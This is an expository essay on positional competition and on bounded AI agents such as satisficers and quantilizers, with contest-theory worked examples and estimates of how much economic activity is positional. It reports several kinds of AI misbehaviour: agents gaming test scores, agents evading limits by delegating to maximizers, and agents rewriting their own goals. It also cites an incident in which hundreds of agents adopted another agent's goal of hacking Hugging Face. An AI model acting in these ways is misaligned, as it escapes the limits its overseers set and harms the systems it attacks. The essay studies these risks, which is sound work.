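# Positional competition and goals with no natural ceiling for AI agents

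## Background: success measured against rivals, and agents built to stop at enough

A company can ask an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal on its own, to fill 500 customer orders, and the agent is finished when the last one ships. If the company instead asks it to outsell a rival, the task has no such end, because the rival can cut its prices or widen its product range, and sales that were high enough in March may be too low in April.

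In positional competition, what a party gains depends on its rank or share relative to others. Firms compete this way for market share, politicians for office and states for military superiority. Economists have written about it under this name since the 1970s. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have designed agents that stop at a good enough result, because an agent that maximizes a single measure can do a lot of damage in the process. Such agents are poorly suited to positional competition, because when the deployer (the firm, state or person that sets an agent to work) has to beat a rival, what counts as enough depends on how well the rival does.

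### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his book *Social Limits to Growth*. In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or leadership positions. Even growth that puts a washing machine in every home can't give every home the best view in town.

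Hirsch never defined "positional good" crisply. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from the way he used the term. A positional good is a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Examples include old master paintings, unspoilt landscapes and leadership jobs. These goods are called positional because supply cannot grow to meet demand, so access goes to whoever ranks highest in something else, usually money or qualifications. Tyssedal imagines a society of ten people with three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If all ten study for another year and keep their order, the same three people still get the jobs, even though everyone has spent an extra year studying.

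In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the Cornell economist Robert Frank (2005) calls a good positional when its value depends strongly on comparison with what others have. He offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house, but that they prefer four weeks of holiday when others get six over two weeks when others get one. Housing is therefore positional, and holiday time is much less so.

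Frank argues that this difference leads to an arms race. Two rival states each divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than the rival is unpleasant, but a state that is less well armed could lose its independence, so each shifts money into weapons, the other follows, and neither ends up safer. The race depends on relative standing mattering more in arms than in consumption. If it mattered equally in both, the penalty for falling behind in consumption would exactly offset the attraction of having more weapons, and neither state would escalate. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) calls the side effect that each party imposes on the other a positional externality. It arises when new purchases change the context in which people judge an existing good, as when some job candidates wear custom-tailored suits and make everyone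 else's suit look worse.

### Scarcity, zero-sum payoffs and concern for rank

Rivalry over a scarce good, zero-sum payoffs and a concern for rank itself can each occur without the others, though writers on these contests often treat them as the same thing.

Two hotel companies that bid for the same stretch of beach may care only about the beach. Tyssedal emphasizes that access to the sea is attractive in its own right, and that its fixed supply is enough to start a wasteful contest among people with no interest in status. Frank similarly argues that such races stem less from envy than from the fact that many important rewards depend on relative position. A family that fails to keep pace with local spending on housing, for example, sends its children to below-average schools. A purchasing agent can likewise end up in a positional contest without it or its deployer having anything like envy,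 simply because only one bidder can win the contract.

A zero-sum game is a stricter kind of contest, in which one side's gain exactly equals the others' loss. Drissen's *A Losing Game* shows that economists and philosophers both call positional competition zero-sum but mean different things. Hirsch and the economists who follow him mean the good itself. If one buyer gets the beachfront plot, another does not, so one plot gained matches one plot lost. Many philosophers since 2006 have meant the *value* of a good to its owner, which depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. Gains and losses in value need not balance. If Ana beats Ben to the leadership of a party, she may gain 5 units of well-being while he loses 1, or 10, depending on how much each wanted the post and what else it brings. Drissen therefore proposes the term "win-lose" for competition in which one person's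 gain always means another's loss, but the total can be above or below zero.

The total is often below zero because rivals spend money and effort only to end up roughly where they started, which Tyssedal reads as one of Hirsch's main points. People outside the contest may still benefit. Bernardino and Araújo (2010), in *On Positional Consumption and Technological Innovation*, point out that if car buyers compete for status through the brand name alone, their rivalry produces no better cars, whereas rivalry over driving performance or comfort should push manufacturers to innovate. Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that the scarcity is real but argue that various mechanisms reduce the potential waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. Calling a contest "positional" therefore does little to settle whether it is bad for society, but it does mean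 that a competitor cannot judge its own result without looking at somebody else's.

How closely an agent must track its rivals depends on what it is competing for. Drissen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar between goods for which only the ranking counts and goods for which the size of the gap counts as well. An agent competing for a single job only needs to be ahead, by any margin. In a housing market, every extra unit of lead or lag changes the payoff, because what a buyer can get for their money depends on how much more the others are willing to spend.

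### What an agent can be told to pursue

These differences also appear in the instructions deployers write. An absolute objective measures success by the agent's own result, such as profit or orders filled. A relative objective measures it against rivals, by market share, rank or a lead in profit. A win-probability objective is to make winning as likely as possible, whatever the margin.

| Instruction to a sales agent | Kind of objective | Upper limit | Can the agent finish? |
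|---|---|---|---|
| Fill 500 orders | Absolute | 500 orders | Yes |
| Earn as much profit as possible | Absolute | None | No |
| Widen the profit lead over the rival | Relative | None | No |
| Take as large a market share as possible | Relative | 100 percent | Only if rivals sell nothing |
| Make it as likely as possible to lead at year's end | Win-probability | Probability of 1 | Only if no chance of losing remains |

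Absolute objectives can also be endless, and some relative ones have a ceiling. Profit is unbounded because more is always possible. A probability of winning cannot exceed 1, but in any real contest it stays below 1, so some improvement always remains. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds nine points, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one. If the objective also counts effort as a negative, the agent will eventually stop because the next gain is too small to justify the effort. If the objective counts only winning, the agent has no such reason to stop, which is one source of the worry that agents told to win will try to gain power over their surroundings.

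### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

How hard an agent pursues a goal is separate from what the goal is. A maximizer always prefers more of what its objective measures. The standard model in economics and machine learning is the expected utility maximizer, which scores each possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest average. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats this rule as an assumption about how an agent picks its means, and stresses that the rule is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

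Real systems manage it only approximately, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, but they still count as agents. A chess program, for example, is goal-directed because it ranks winning above losing.

A satisficer accepts any result above a set threshold and then stops looking for better. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who called the threshold an aspiration level. One algorithm that follows it, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, faces a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. As *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes it, the algorithm stops exploring as soon as it finds an option that exceeds the aspiration level. It gives each option a score,

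score = (share of past trials) × (average payoff − aspiration level),

and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose option A pays 0.7 on average, option B pays 0.5 and the aspiration level is 0.6. A's score is positive and grows each time the agent picks it, so the agent settles on A. Now raise the level to 0.8. Both scores are negative, and using A more often drags its score further down until B looks better. The scores balance when A takes 75 percent of the trials and B the remaining 25, which means that the agent keeps going back to the worse option indefinitely. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports the general pattern: exploration does not settle when the level is too high. In a contest this is an awkward property. A satisficer whose threshold is "better than the rival" may never reach it against a strong rival, and may then perform worse than it would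 have with a modest target.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, as a more exact version of satisficing. Her design needs a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction, say the top 10 percent. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives her main guarantee that the expected harm from relying on a top-10-percent quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on the base distribution, or 100 times for the top 1 percent.

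Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* of the distribution makes any one action at most 1/*q* times as likely. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, one of them disastrous but with a very high score. A random pick selects it once in 1,000 times, a top-10-percent quantilizer once in 100, and a top-1-percent quantilizer once in 10. A maximizer picks it every time if its score is the highest. The guarantee weakens with repetition, because an agent that picks afresh in each of *n* rounds can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely. Most commercial rivalry resembles a repeated game, and MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in such games.

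Satisficers and quantilizers are both limited agents, a term for any agent whose ambition is bounded by design, whether through a threshold, a budget, a time limit or restricted search. Another kind of limited agent has a range to aim for instead of a single threshold. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the agent is given a set of acceptable average outcomes, such as ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than one euro each. Many plans meet such a goal, so the designer can favour the more cautious ones. An agent can also be limited on only some criteria. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a language model optimizes one primary objective and only has to meet thresholds on the others. If the primary objective were to win a contest, nothing in this design would cap how hard the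 agent tried to win.

### Why alignment researchers want limits

The case for limits rests on the gap between what a deployer cares about and what it can write down. Taylor's example is an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a kitchen agent's score rises with both meals prepared and customer satisfaction, but the highest score the kitchen can physically achieve comes from sacrificing satisfaction completely for more meals. The paper concedes that, on an optimistic reading, its results show only that such catastrophic scoring measures exist and leave open how likely they are. According to *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a stand-in measure tracks the real goal under familiar conditions, but aggressive optimization tends to lead outside them.

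Limits also have weaknesses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the quantilizer's fraction as a setting that can be adjusted in a way that seems to improve performance but raises risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A deployer competing with a rival has an obvious reason to make that adjustment. Delegation is another problem, because a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very good way to clear a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution. That argument gets weaker as companies start to hand decisions to optimizing software routinely, because the action is then no longer bizarre. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the agents it builds.

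There is little evidence from working systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that most of the approaches it discusses for limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier systems, and it leaves open whether they can be made competitive. The exception it names is training that rewards each step according to an overseer's approval of the plan, which made language-model agents game test scores less.

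### The deployer's payoff and the agent's objective

A deployer's payoff is what the firm or state gets from the contest, and it need not match the agent's objective, which is the instruction or score that governs the agent's choices. A company in a market where the leader takes nearly everything can still tell one agent to fill 500 orders by Friday and another to keep refunds below 2 percent, and leave the goal of leading the market to its managers. Dima and colleagues note that the same structure can exist inside a single system, where the top level maximizes and passes bounded subtasks to the levels below. The company's only loss from the limits is then what it gives up when the parts stop early. But this structure still has a maximizer at the top, so it is reassuring only if the deployer can trust that maximizer.

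The opposite mismatch can occur when a company whose profits hardly depend on its rivals still tells its agent to beat them. An agent may also act on a goal that no person gave it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site.

Whether limited agents can remain competitive therefore depends on how much of demand is positional and whether they lose the contests with the highest stakes. If most customers want orders filled and few want a rival beaten, agents that stop at enough can do most of the work. But a small positional share would still be a serious problem if it included the arms races, where, on Frank's account, the party that falls behind may lose its independence.

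## Testing whether a fixed limit loses the contest

Economists often study contests of this kind with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Two parties spend effort on a prize, and neither gets its effort back. Spending more improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If one party spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent *r*, or decisiveness, sets how strongly a lead in effort determines who wins. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls the case of r = 1 a lottery, because each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A party that supplies 60 percent of the effort wins 60 percent of the time. With r = 2 the same party wins 69 percent of the time, and with r = 10 it wins 98 percent.

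### What a limit of 10 costs

Suppose the prize is worth 100, r = 1, and both parties maximize their expected payoff, which is 100 times the chance of winning, minus the effort. Each then spends 25, because at that point one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Each wins half the time and nets 25 on average. Neither can gain by changing only its own effort, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

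If one agent's effort is fixed at 10, its rival's payoff from effort *x* is 100*x*/(*x* + 10) − *x*. This peaks when (*x* + 10)² = 1,000, so the rival's best effort is about 21.6. The limited agent then wins 32 percent of the time and nets about 21.6, while the rival nets about 46.8. If both stop at 10, each nets 40.

The limit therefore cuts the agent's victories by more than a third but its payoff by only about a seventh, because the agent also saves 15 in effort. With a looser limit of 20, the agent wins 45 percent of the time and nets 24.7, almost as much as it would without a limit. The rival's payoff changes most, nearly doubling when the limit is 10. A company that looks only at its own accounts would hardly notice the limit, but it should care if the rival can do something dangerous with the extra money.

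A limit may also be too high to affect behavior. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general formula for equilibrium effort when r = 1, for any number of contestants, even if they value the prize differently. With ten identical contestants and a prize of 100, each spends only 9, so an agent with a limit of 10 behaves like a maximizer. If there are instead two maximizers, and one values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, the second spends 11.1 and wins a third of the time. To an observer, an agent capped at 10 therefore looks much like a competitor who values the prize half as much.

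However, restraint on both sides can attract newcomers. When two maximizers spend 50 between them, a third party has a reason to enter only if it values the prize at more than 50. That threshold falls to 20 when two limited agents spend 20 between them.

### How decisiveness changes the cost

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) derives a condition that holds at any level of decisiveness, *r*, where both sides settle on a fixed effort. In the simple two-party case, each side spends *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) × the prize, where *p* is its chance of winning. Two equal maximizers each have *p* = ½, so with a prize of 100, each spends 25*r*. The table compares them with a pair in which one agent always spends 10 and its rival knows this and makes its best reply.

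| Decisiveness *r* | Each of two maximizers spends | Each of two maximizers nets | Agent limited to 10 wins | Limited agent nets | Its rival spends | Its rival nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 47% | 37.3 | 12.5 | 40.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 32% | 21.6 | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 21% | 10.6 | 24.6 | 54.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 14% | 4.3 | 24.5 | 61.2 |

As decisiveness rises, the limited agent's share of victories falls from nearly half to one in seven. Its payoff also falls, but so does the payoff of two maximizers competing with each other, because they spend more on the same prize. At r = 2, the two maximizers together spend the prize's full value. The limited agent earns more than either of them because its rival can see its limit and halves its own spending in response.

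Whether a limit "loses" depends on whether the deployer counts money or victories. A limit of 10 costs at most a few units of money anywhere in this table, but it reduces victories slightly at r = 0.5 and greatly at r = 2. Beyond that range, the limited agent also starts to lose money. At r = 3, it wins 8 percent of the time and loses about 2 units on average.

### When the higher effort always wins

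The all-pay contest is the extreme case, in which the side that puts in more effort always wins and neither side gets its effort back. A rival who knows that an agent stops at 10 puts in slightly more than 10, wins the prize of 100 and nets almost 90. The limited agent loses its 10 every time, so it would do better not to enter.

Keeping the limit secret helps a great deal in the all-pay contest. Two maximizers there can't settle on a fixed effort, since each could always outbid the other by a little, so in equilibrium each picks an effort at random between 0 and 100. If a rival unaware of the limit does the same, an agent that spends 10 wins 10 percent of the time and breaks even. In the lottery contest, secrecy hurts the limited agent. A rival unaware of the limit would spend its usual 25, and the limited agent would net 18.6, three units less than when the rival knows. A deployer therefore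 has reason to hide a limit in a decisive contest like the all-pay and to announce it in an indecisive one like the lottery.

A player with a visible limit can still win an all-pay contest if the limit is high enough and the rival has something to lose by failing. *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures* (Pannunzio, Shaffer and colleagues, 2026) models two players who move one after the other. More effort raises a player's risk of failing outright, as when an athlete pushes hard enough to get injured. The second player sees what the first has achieved and either matches it exactly, since ties go to the second player, or gives up. If failing would hurt the second player as much as winning would benefit it, and the risk rises linearly with effort, it gives up whenever the first player has reached at least half of the second player's maximum. If failing would do it no harm,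 it will match any effort up to its own maximum, so a limit below that won't deter it.

### Lost rounds add up

These payoffs are for a single contest, but firms and states usually compete more than once. Suppose the lottery contest with r = 1 repeats ten times and each party keeps what it earns. On average, the limited agent accumulates 216 and its rival 468. If the rival can use its savings to make production cheaper or buy better equipment, it enters the eleventh round as a stronger opponent, and the small loss in the agent's own payoff understates the damage.

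Elimination compounds the disadvantage of a low win rate. An agent that wins 32 percent of its contests survives three knockout rounds about 3 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for an agent that wins half.

Early losses matter even without savings or knockouts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses contests made up of several battles, in which a player fights for the difference between its prospects after a win and after a loss. Under this analysis, two maximizers in a best-of-three contest with a prize of 100 and r = 1 each expect to net 18 at the start. After one battle, the winner expects 67.2 and the loser 1.6. The loser has so little to fight for that it spends 4.7 in the second battle, while the leader spends 14.1, and the loser wins the prize only one time in eight. An agent that holds back in the first battle to save effort will usually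 end up in the loser's position.

### Does competition select for maximizers?

An agent can be fully autonomous and still limited, such as one that fills 500 orders without supervision and then stops. In a 2016 essay on tool and agent AIs, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act on their own will outcompete systems that only advise people, so users will keep turning tools into agents. Some writers on AI conclude that limited agents will disappear, but Branwen's argument is about autonomy and doesn't support that conclusion.

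Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents meet all three because companies adapt agents to different tasks, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever works. He then compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The two usually behave alike, but when an undetected crime would be advantageous, only the second can commit it. He expects agents with weaker constraints to outperform and displace those with stronger ones over many generations.

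A ceiling on effort is also a constraint, so the argument should apply to agents that have one, but it has a gap. Extra options can't hurt an agent that acts alone, but they can in a contest, because the rival reacts to them. At r = 2, the agent capped at 10 earned 4.3, while an uncapped one earned nothing. That is enough for the capped agent to survive if selection only requires agents to avoid a loss. If they must out-earn their neighbours, it is at risk, because its rival earned 61.2.

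Selection of the second kind doesn't favour ordinary profit maximizers either. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that the behaviour that survives evolution in these contests differs from Nash equilibrium, and that total spending can exceed the value of the prize. In a two-party lottery contest for a prize of 100, an agent that spends 50 against a rival's 25 wins two thirds of the time and nets 16.7 on average, while the rival nets 8.3. Both would have earned more at 25 each, but imitators copy the big spender because it earns more than its rival. Spending stabilizes only when both spend 50 and neither earns anything on average. At r = 1.5 the stable level is 75 each, or 150 in total.

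This happens because the field is small, so hurting one rival noticeably improves an agent's relative position. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) makes the general point that evolution in a finite population need not lead to Nash equilibrium. A market with two or three large suppliers is a small population, and selection there may favour agents that are more aggressive than any sensible owner would want.

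In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the premise that AI development is natural selection of this kind. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow when people direct the process. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that blind selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in living things.

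Their reply works well for a household assistant, since its buyers can reject a model that lies to them. It is less convincing for an agent that bids for contracts or plans military operations. People choose such agents deliberately, but they want to win, and those who choose badly may go out of business, so deliberate selection can favour much the same traits as blind selection. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could suspend the competition.

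### Limited agents as partners

Agents also need suppliers, allies and customers, and a limit may be an advantage in dealing with them. A limited agent has few reasons to break a deal, and they are fairly easy to foresee. A purchasing agent that needs 500 parts might default when its stock runs low, and its partner can watch the stock. A profit maximizer might keep its agreements for years, then break one when its forecasts favour doing so.

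In the Tullock contest, two agents that can trust each other to stop at 10 net 40 each. If one cheats and spends 21.6, it earns 46.8 that round, but only 25 a round afterwards if the other responds by spending without limit. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of another round is at least 31 percent. In the all-pay contest, the cheat earns 90 and both agents earn nothing afterwards, so the chance of another round has to be at least 56 percent. Partners are therefore harder to trust in more decisive contests, where an agent also loses more by holding back.

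Maximizers can have this advantage too. In this example, two patient maximizers would also hold back, for purely selfish reasons, and contracts or audits can make them reliable in other settings. A maximizer can also imitate a modest partner until a rare opportunity comes along. Limited agents also have a weakness, since anyone who knows which quantity an agent keeps in balance can try to manipulate it, for example by falsifying the stock count. But a maximizer with a wrong picture of the world is open to similar tricks, so this weakness does little to settle which kind of agent does better.

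In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that the value of trust could lead an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least human-level ability across the board, to rewrite its own goals. It might want to genuinely care about its partners, because a promise is more credible from an agent that values keeping it. This helps only if others can at least partly observe the change. An AGI far stronger than everyone else has no reason to make such a change, but one that faces a few powerful peers would probably adjust some of its goals.

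Miller and his co-authors call the extreme case a hyper-competitive environment. Many AGIs with the same technology compete, without coordinating, for resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. In one example, random pairs of AGIs play a game every day, and an agent earns more resources when it devotes a larger share of its goals to influencing others. If many agents are close to starvation, that share rises towards 100 percent, and whatever they originally valued almost disappears from their goals.

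Competition can help limited agents by rewarding trustworthiness, but under enough pressure it would also weaken their limits, since a limit is one more thing an agent could give up to survive. The argument is purely theoretical and depends on agents that can change what they value. Companies can produce a similar effect today by loosening an agent's limits after each lost contract.

### Near-best play can be stable

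Another defence of limited agents comes from game theory. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, give each player a number *k* and call the player satisfied if its action is among its *k* best replies to the other players' actions. An outcome is a satisficing equilibrium when every player is satisfied. If *k* = 1 for every player, this is a Nash equilibrium without randomization.

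Pradelski and Tarbush prove that such outcomes are very common in games with many players. Only about 63 percent of games have a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. But if one player accepts its second-best reply while the others optimize, a stable outcome exists in all but a tiny fraction of games, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. A population with an agent that doesn't fully optimize can therefore reach a stable outcome.

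The theorem doesn't hold if a designer chooses in advance which player is the satisficer. In that case, the share of games without a stable outcome no longer shrinks toward zero. A company that builds one limited agent and sends it into a market of maximizers is in this situation.

An outcome can also be stable when one player earns much less than the other. In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If one player asks for 19 and the other, a satisficer, asks for 20, the first gets 39 and the satisficer gets 20. Asking for 18 would have earned it 38, but 20 is its second-best reply, so the outcome counts as stable when *k* = 2, even though the satisficer earns only about half as much as its opponent.

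The second-best action can thus pay much less than the best, because the concept ranks actions without measuring the gaps between them. A limit on effort can also rank well below what "near-best" suggests. In the lottery contest, when the rival spends 21.6, every whole-number effort from 11 to 46 pays better than 10, so an agent limited to 10 is playing its 37th-best reply. It loses little by doing so, but only because the payoffs near the top are fairly close together.

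### Limits on spending, search, time and goals

So far, "limited" has mostly meant a cap on spending. Other limits in use have different drawbacks, and a deployer can often choose the one with the least serious drawbacks.

A spending limit makes an agent win less often, by an amount that depends on how decisive spending is, but it doesn't necessarily make planning harder. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (2020) studies players who divide fixed budgets over a series of Tullock battles, and finds an equilibrium in which everyone spends in proportion to each battle's value. If one agent has a budget of 10 and its rival has 30, and they meet in five equally valuable battles with r = 1, they spend 2 and 6 on each battle. The poorer agent wins a quarter of the battles on average, and it can't improve on this by spreading its budget differently while its rival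 spends proportionally.

Restricting an agent's search reduces the quality of its choices. An agent that examines only 16 of 20 options and takes the best of them will get at least the fifth-best overall, since it can miss at most four better ones. How much this matters depends on how far the fifth-best option falls behind the best. Klunover and Morgan (2018), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, study a related restriction, in which contestants can choose only certain levels of effort. When two players are identical, every equilibrium stays near the unrestricted one, but this no longer holds when they value the prize differently. Limiting an agent to a coarse set of options is therefore fairly safe against an equal opponent, but riskier against one that values the prize more.

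If a time limit makes an agent stop on Friday, a rival that can still act on Saturday sees the agent's final result and gets the last move. In a lottery-like contest, this does the agent little harm. In an all-pay contest, the rival can match or slightly exceed the result, as the second player does in the model that Pannunzio and colleagues analyse. A deadline is much safer when it applies to everyone, as with sealed bids.

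A limit on the goal has no effect until the agent reaches it, after which the agent forgoes any further gains. The deployer's wording of the goal matters a great deal. A target of 500 orders stays the same whatever the rival sells. A 40 percent chance of winning is also a ceiling, but an agent told to maintain it must adjust its effort to the rival's. With r = 1, it spends two thirds of what the rival spends. The rival then can't raise its own chance above 60 percent by spending more, and if it understands this, it has no reason to escalate. To respond this way, the agent needs to see the rival's effort, react quickly, and have a budget large enough to make its response believable. An agent that meets these conditions can keep its 40 percent chance under a bounded goal, where a fixed budget of 10 would lose two contests out of three.

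## Estimating how much economic activity is positional

There is no accepted figure for the share of economic activity that is positional. Economists have counted jobs, added up spending, asked people what they would choose and measured individual contests, but these methods estimate slightly different things. The estimates still matter to a deployer, because an agent that stops at 10 gives up more than a third of its wins in the lottery contest. How serious that loss is depends on how much of the agent's work consists of such contests.

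### Counting jobs

In Project Syndicate's *The Zero-Sum Economy*, Adair Turner, a former chairman of the UK Financial Services Authority, counts occupations by asking whether more skill and effort in a job can raise human welfare, given the skill and effort on the other side. A fundraiser who diverts donations from one charity to another fails this test, however worthwhile her cause. Turner thinks the same is true of brand advertisers, tax accountants and revenue officials, much of financial trading, and cybercriminals and the experts companies employ against them. He also includes teachers who try to get their pupils higher grades than other pupils.

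His figures cover much broader groups than this list. Management and administration account for 17.6 percent of US jobs and 30 percent of all pay, according to numbers he takes from the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini. Over twenty years, finance and business services grew from 15 to 18 percent of US jobs and from 20 to 24 percent of measured output.

These figures are upper bounds at best. The 17.6 percent includes a warehouse manager who schedules deliveries so that trucks don't queue, which takes nothing from anyone. The figures also don't limit the total for the whole economy, because they miss people like a car maker's tax accountants, who work outside the finance sector. Adding the two figures would count a bank's managers twice. The choice of unit matters too, because managers and administrators earn about twice as much per job as everyone else, so any zero-sum work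 they do is a larger share of spending than of employment.

A related approach counts "guard labour", the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev's term for work that keeps order and enforces claims instead of producing goods. In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) count only occupations devoted to getting work out of employees. They find that these occupations grew from 19.5 percent of the US labour force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017, and that more supervisory jobs in an area lower the wages of non-supervisors. The wage result fits the idea that supervisors help employers win a contest over pay and effort.

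However, that contest is between an employer and its own staff. An AI agent that took over a supervisor's work would have no rival firm to beat, and much of that work is training and coordination. The 29.4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about how often agents will face competitors.

### Counting what people spend on taking and defending

Economists call effort spent obtaining existing wealth, instead of creating more, "rent-seeking". *The social cost of rent-seeking* (Laband and Sophocleus, 1988) was a first attempt to add up its cost. Gordon Tullock, whose contest model appears in the previous section, edited the journal that published it. The editor wrote in a note that the approach had obvious weaknesses, admitted being unable to think of a better one, and asked whether readers could.

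Laband and Sophocleus (1992) later made a larger count in *An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States*. They added up what Americans spent in 1985 to bring about or prevent transfers that were neither exchange nor charity, including both private efforts and efforts to use the state. The total was nearly $1 trillion, when gross national product was just over $4 trillion.

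Laband later produced another total with George McClintock, which came to only $549 billion for 1997, although the economy had grown in the meantime. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Edgar Browning went through its components. Five of them make up almost three quarters of the total:

| Component, 1997 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| National defence (part of the budget) | 154 |
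| Tort litigation | 92 |
| Commercial and institutional security | 72 |
| Tax compliance | 51 |
| Police | 33 |

Browning objects that few economists would call defence and police spending a waste. The total also includes locks, about $3 million of them for snowmobiles, and he doesn't consider sensible precautions wasteful. He thinks only the $7.5 billion spent on lobbying, about one seventieth of the total, might be rent-seeking in Tullock's sense.

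The objection works against reading the $549 billion as a loss to society. It matters less for deciding where limited agents would struggle, because spending can be both worthwhile and positional. A country may be right to buy air defences, but how many it needs still depends on what its rivals can launch. Defence, police, security and litigation, which together come to $351 billion, all involve an opponent. Tax compliance mostly doesn't, since filling in a form correctly is a task an agent can finish.

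Anderson (2021), in *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States*, estimates that crime costs the country $4.71 to $5.76 trillion a year, or $2.86 to $3.92 trillion excluding the money and goods that criminals take from victims. His total includes police, courts and private deterrence, as well as fear, agony and time lost to recovery. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017*, estimate $2.6 trillion for a different range of crimes, of which $620 billion is monetary and the rest is lost quality of life.

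These estimates measure damage, including victims' suffering, which is real harm but not a resource anyone uses to compete. A measure of positional competition would have to count the resources thieves put into stealing and everyone else puts into stopping them. It would also have to include lawful contests, which crime statistics leave out.

### Asking people what they would choose

A third approach is to ask people what they prefer. In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked American students to choose between doing better in absolute terms and doing better than others. About 48 percent preferred a lower income that was high for their society to a higher income that was low for it. Only 20 percent preferred having one week of holiday when others had none to having two weeks when others had four.

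Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, repeated such questions with varying amounts, so that they could estimate how strong the preference was. They asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose the society that would be best for an imagined grandchild. In one version of their model, satisfaction is

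own income ÷ (average income)^γ.

If γ is 0, only the person's own income counts, and if γ is 1, only its ratio to the average does. Suppose the grandchild earns $2,500 in a society where the average is $3,000, or $2,040 in one where the average is $2,000. At γ = 0.5, both score about 45.6, so a student who can't decide between them has a γ of about 0.5. A student who prefers the second society, where the grandchild earns less but is above average, has a higher γ.

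The average was 0.45, meaning that 45 percent of the benefit of a small raise came from moving up relative to other people. That part disappears if everyone gets the same raise. Cars and housing scored higher than holidays and insurance, as Frank would predict, but relative standing mattered for holidays too. On one holiday question, about half the Costa Rican students chose the positional option, while only a fifth of the Americans had.

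Most students were far from the average. Some 44 percent had a γ below 0.1 and 31 percent had one above 1, so they cared almost entirely about either absolute or relative income. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some may have used a simple rule to get through a difficult exercise, or answered in line with how they like to see themselves. The researchers excluded the 13.5 percent whose answers to the income questions were inconsistent.

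Other surveys show how much the setting matters. In *Status Buying Responses in a Survey of Students*, a majority of US undergraduates wanted to buy status, but that majority disappeared once they had better information about social mobility and amenities such as health care. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* goes further, arguing that people's actual choices reveal an interest in real income, not relative income. By contrast, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed a large sample of the German population and found the most positional answers for household income and children's IQ.

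Even a perfect survey of this kind would miss the positional contests that start without any concern for rank.

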